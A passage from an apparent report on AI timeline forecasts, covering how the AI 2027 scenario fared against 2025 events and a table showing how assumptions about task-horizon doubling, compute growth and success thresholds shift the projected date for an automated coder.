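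The group has also checked *AI 2027* against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A critic at Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, while AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. METR's assessment, if correct, is a stronger reply, because Lifland and colleagues estimate that it puts the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

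### How far each assumption moves the date

These dates are sensitive to the assumptions behind them, as the table below shows for Kokotajlo's April requirement for an Automated Coder, which is 80% success on year-long tasks. The first row starts from an 80% horizon of 8 hours in September 2026 and doubles it every 3.6 months, counting a year as 2,000 working hours. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

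| Assumption | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | February 2029 | |
| The horizon doubles every 7 months | May 2031 | 27 months later |
| The target is work in which AI's horizon is a hundred times shorter | February 2031 | 24 months later |
| Compute growth slows now from 4× to 2.5× a year (Whitfill and colleagues' model) | April 2030 | 15 months later |
| The requirement is three years, not one | July 2029 | 6 months later |
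| The current horizon is half as long as METR thinks | May 2029 | 4 months later |
| 50% success is enough | May 2028 | 8 months earlier |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | May 2028 | 8 months earlier |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before | December 2027 | 14 months earlier |

The forecasters are very uncertain about the required horizon, but it affects the forecast date less than the pace of doubling does. Tripling the required horizon delays the date by six months, while returning to the 2019 to 2025 pace delays it by more than two years. A 2027 date requires doubling times to keep getting shorter, and so far the case for that rests mostly on one company's redacted data.

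Forecasters also should avoid counting AI's help twice. The doubling time of 3.6 months is based on models that developers built partly with AI in 2025 and 2026. A forecaster who halves this time because METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic is adding a speed-up that the trend may already include.
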